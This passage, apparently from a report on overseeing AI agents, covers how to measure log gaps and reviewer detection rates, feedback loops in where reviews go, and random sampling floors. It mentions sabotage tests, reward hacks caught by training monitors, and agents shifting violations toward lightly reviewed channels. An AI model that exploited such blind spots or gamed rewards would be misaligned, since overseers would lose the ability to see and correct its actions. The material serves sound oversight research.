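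Sending one marked action through each route, as recommended earlier, shows whether the log can record that route at all. Measuring how often the log fails requires many more marked actions. If 300 of them all appear in the log, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If 12 of the 300 are missing, the log probably misses about 4% of actions, so 9,600 entries would suggest a true total of about 10,000.

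These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which they are not if someone sends all 300 during a quiet minute. Shaw makes a similar point about the 125,112 decisions. Treating each as a separate test would put the failure rate below 0.0024%, but losses tend to happen in the fraction of a second around a fault. Only five database crashes occurred under the normal setting, and five crashes without a loss are compatible with a loss in as many as 45% of crashes. The company should therefore spread its test actions over busy and quiet periods, and include some during deliberate outages.

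Planted actions can expose a problem that capture-recapture misses. If the company runs a test script of 50 operations through the batch tool and finds only one log entry, it knows that the log does not list the tool's operations individually. The same test would show that the route used for the 50 unseen actions in the opening example is not logged, provided the company knew that the route existed. To detect actions on a route it did not know about, the company would need outside evidence, such as customer files turning up where they should not.

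Planted violations can also test reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to subvert research work in a controlled environment, for example by sabotaging experiments, and reporting the percentage of its attempts that the organisation detects. That percentage estimates the detection probability *d*, but it may be too high because a controlled test can differ from real work and its designers can include only violations they have thought of.

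Anthropic tested its monitoring of model training by using known reward hacks, ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring reliably detected around 90% of them. It did less well in a harsher test that Anthropic considers unrealistically adversarial. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their systems, so an overseer should repeat its tests after each major change.

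### Why past findings mislead

A company can find violations only in the channels it reviews. If it has never reviewed uploads, its records will show no violations there, however many there are. This is a problem if the company wants to move its reviewers to the channels where they found the most violations.

The problem remains when every channel gets some review. Suppose 10% of e-mail actions and 11% of chat actions are violations. The company has 1,000 reviews a week. It starts with 500 on each channel, then divides each week's reviews in proportion to the previous week's findings. It expects 50 findings from e-mail and 55 from chat in the first week, so it gives chat 55/105 of the second week's reviews, or 52.4%. Chat now produces more findings both because its violation rate is higher and because it gets more reviews, so its share rises to 54.8% in the third week.

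| Week | Chat's share of reviews, based on findings | Chat's share with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 52.4% |
| 11 | 72.2% | 52.4% |
| 21 | 87.1% | 52.4% |
| 51 | 99.2% | 52.4% |

After a year, the company has almost stopped reviewing e-mail, although e-mail is nearly as bad as chat. Its figures appear to justify this, since almost all its findings now come from chat.

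*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same loop using an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an area, and a ball drawn at random determines where an officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes almost always to the second. The outcome is the same as in the company's case, but it takes longer to reach because the urn keeps all past findings.

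The problem can occur even when both areas have the same crime rate. The long-run split between them then depends on chance and the number of balls each starts with. If each starts with one ball, every split is equally likely, so the police could end up sending nine-tenths of their patrols to one of two identical areas.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the loop using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When they compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the one with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. A company's equivalent would be customer complaints, which don't depend on which channels it reviews.

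They correct for this by discarding findings in proportion to how often the police visit. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate of 10%, and the police make 90 visits to one and ten to the other. On average, the visits produce nine findings in the first area and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first area's findings and 10% of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 in each. Dividing each area's findings by its number of visits gives the same comparison without discarding data. In the company example, either method keeps chat's share at 52.4%.

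The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate and that patrols do not change that rate. But an agent that weighs gain against penalty would commit fewer violations where review is heavier. If heavy review of chat deters violations there, reviewers will find few violations per review, and moving them to other channels will bring the violations back. A company can use corrected findings to estimate where violations are happening, but it should still set its recording rates according to what the agent stands to gain on each channel.

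### A random share on every channel

No correction can work on a channel that is never reviewed, because there are no findings to correct. The overseer therefore needs to record and review at least a small random share of the actions on every channel that can be recorded, whatever past findings suggest.

Suppose a company reviews a random 35% of uploads and 2% of chat messages, and finds seven violations in uploads and four in chat. Dividing each count by the fraction reviewed gives an estimate of 20 violations in uploads and 200 in chat, so chat probably has ten times as many violations even though the review found fewer there. The chat estimate is rough because it is based on only four findings. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 510, but even 55 is well above the estimate for uploads.

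Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested this approach on US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns because they look suspicious, and it audits a random sample to estimate how much tax people underpay. The researchers used past random audits, whose results they knew, and had several programs choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The table shows the results for 2006 to 2014. Scatter is the standard deviation of the error across 20 trials.

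| How the program chose returns | Extra tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predicted, with a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| At random, but favouring risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Choosing a tenth of returns at random cut the average error by more than half. It may have reduced revenue, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Auditing entirely at random found much less tax and bothered more honest people, since 53% of those audits changed the tax due by less than $200, compared with 37% under the first method.

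A small random sample is too noisy to use alone. When Henderson and colleagues based their estimate only on the random tenth, about 60 returns a year, the scatter rose to 37%. The method in the last row uses all the audited returns and weights each one according to its chance of selection. This removes the bias but leaves a lot of scatter. Setting a minimum audit rate for every risk group helps reduce this scatter.

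The size of the floor depends on how quickly the overseer needs to notice a change. Suppose a company reviews 20 random actions a week on each channel. If 5% of the actions on a previously clean channel become violations, the company has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If only one action in 10,000 is a violation, the company would need almost ten years on average to find one with the same floor.
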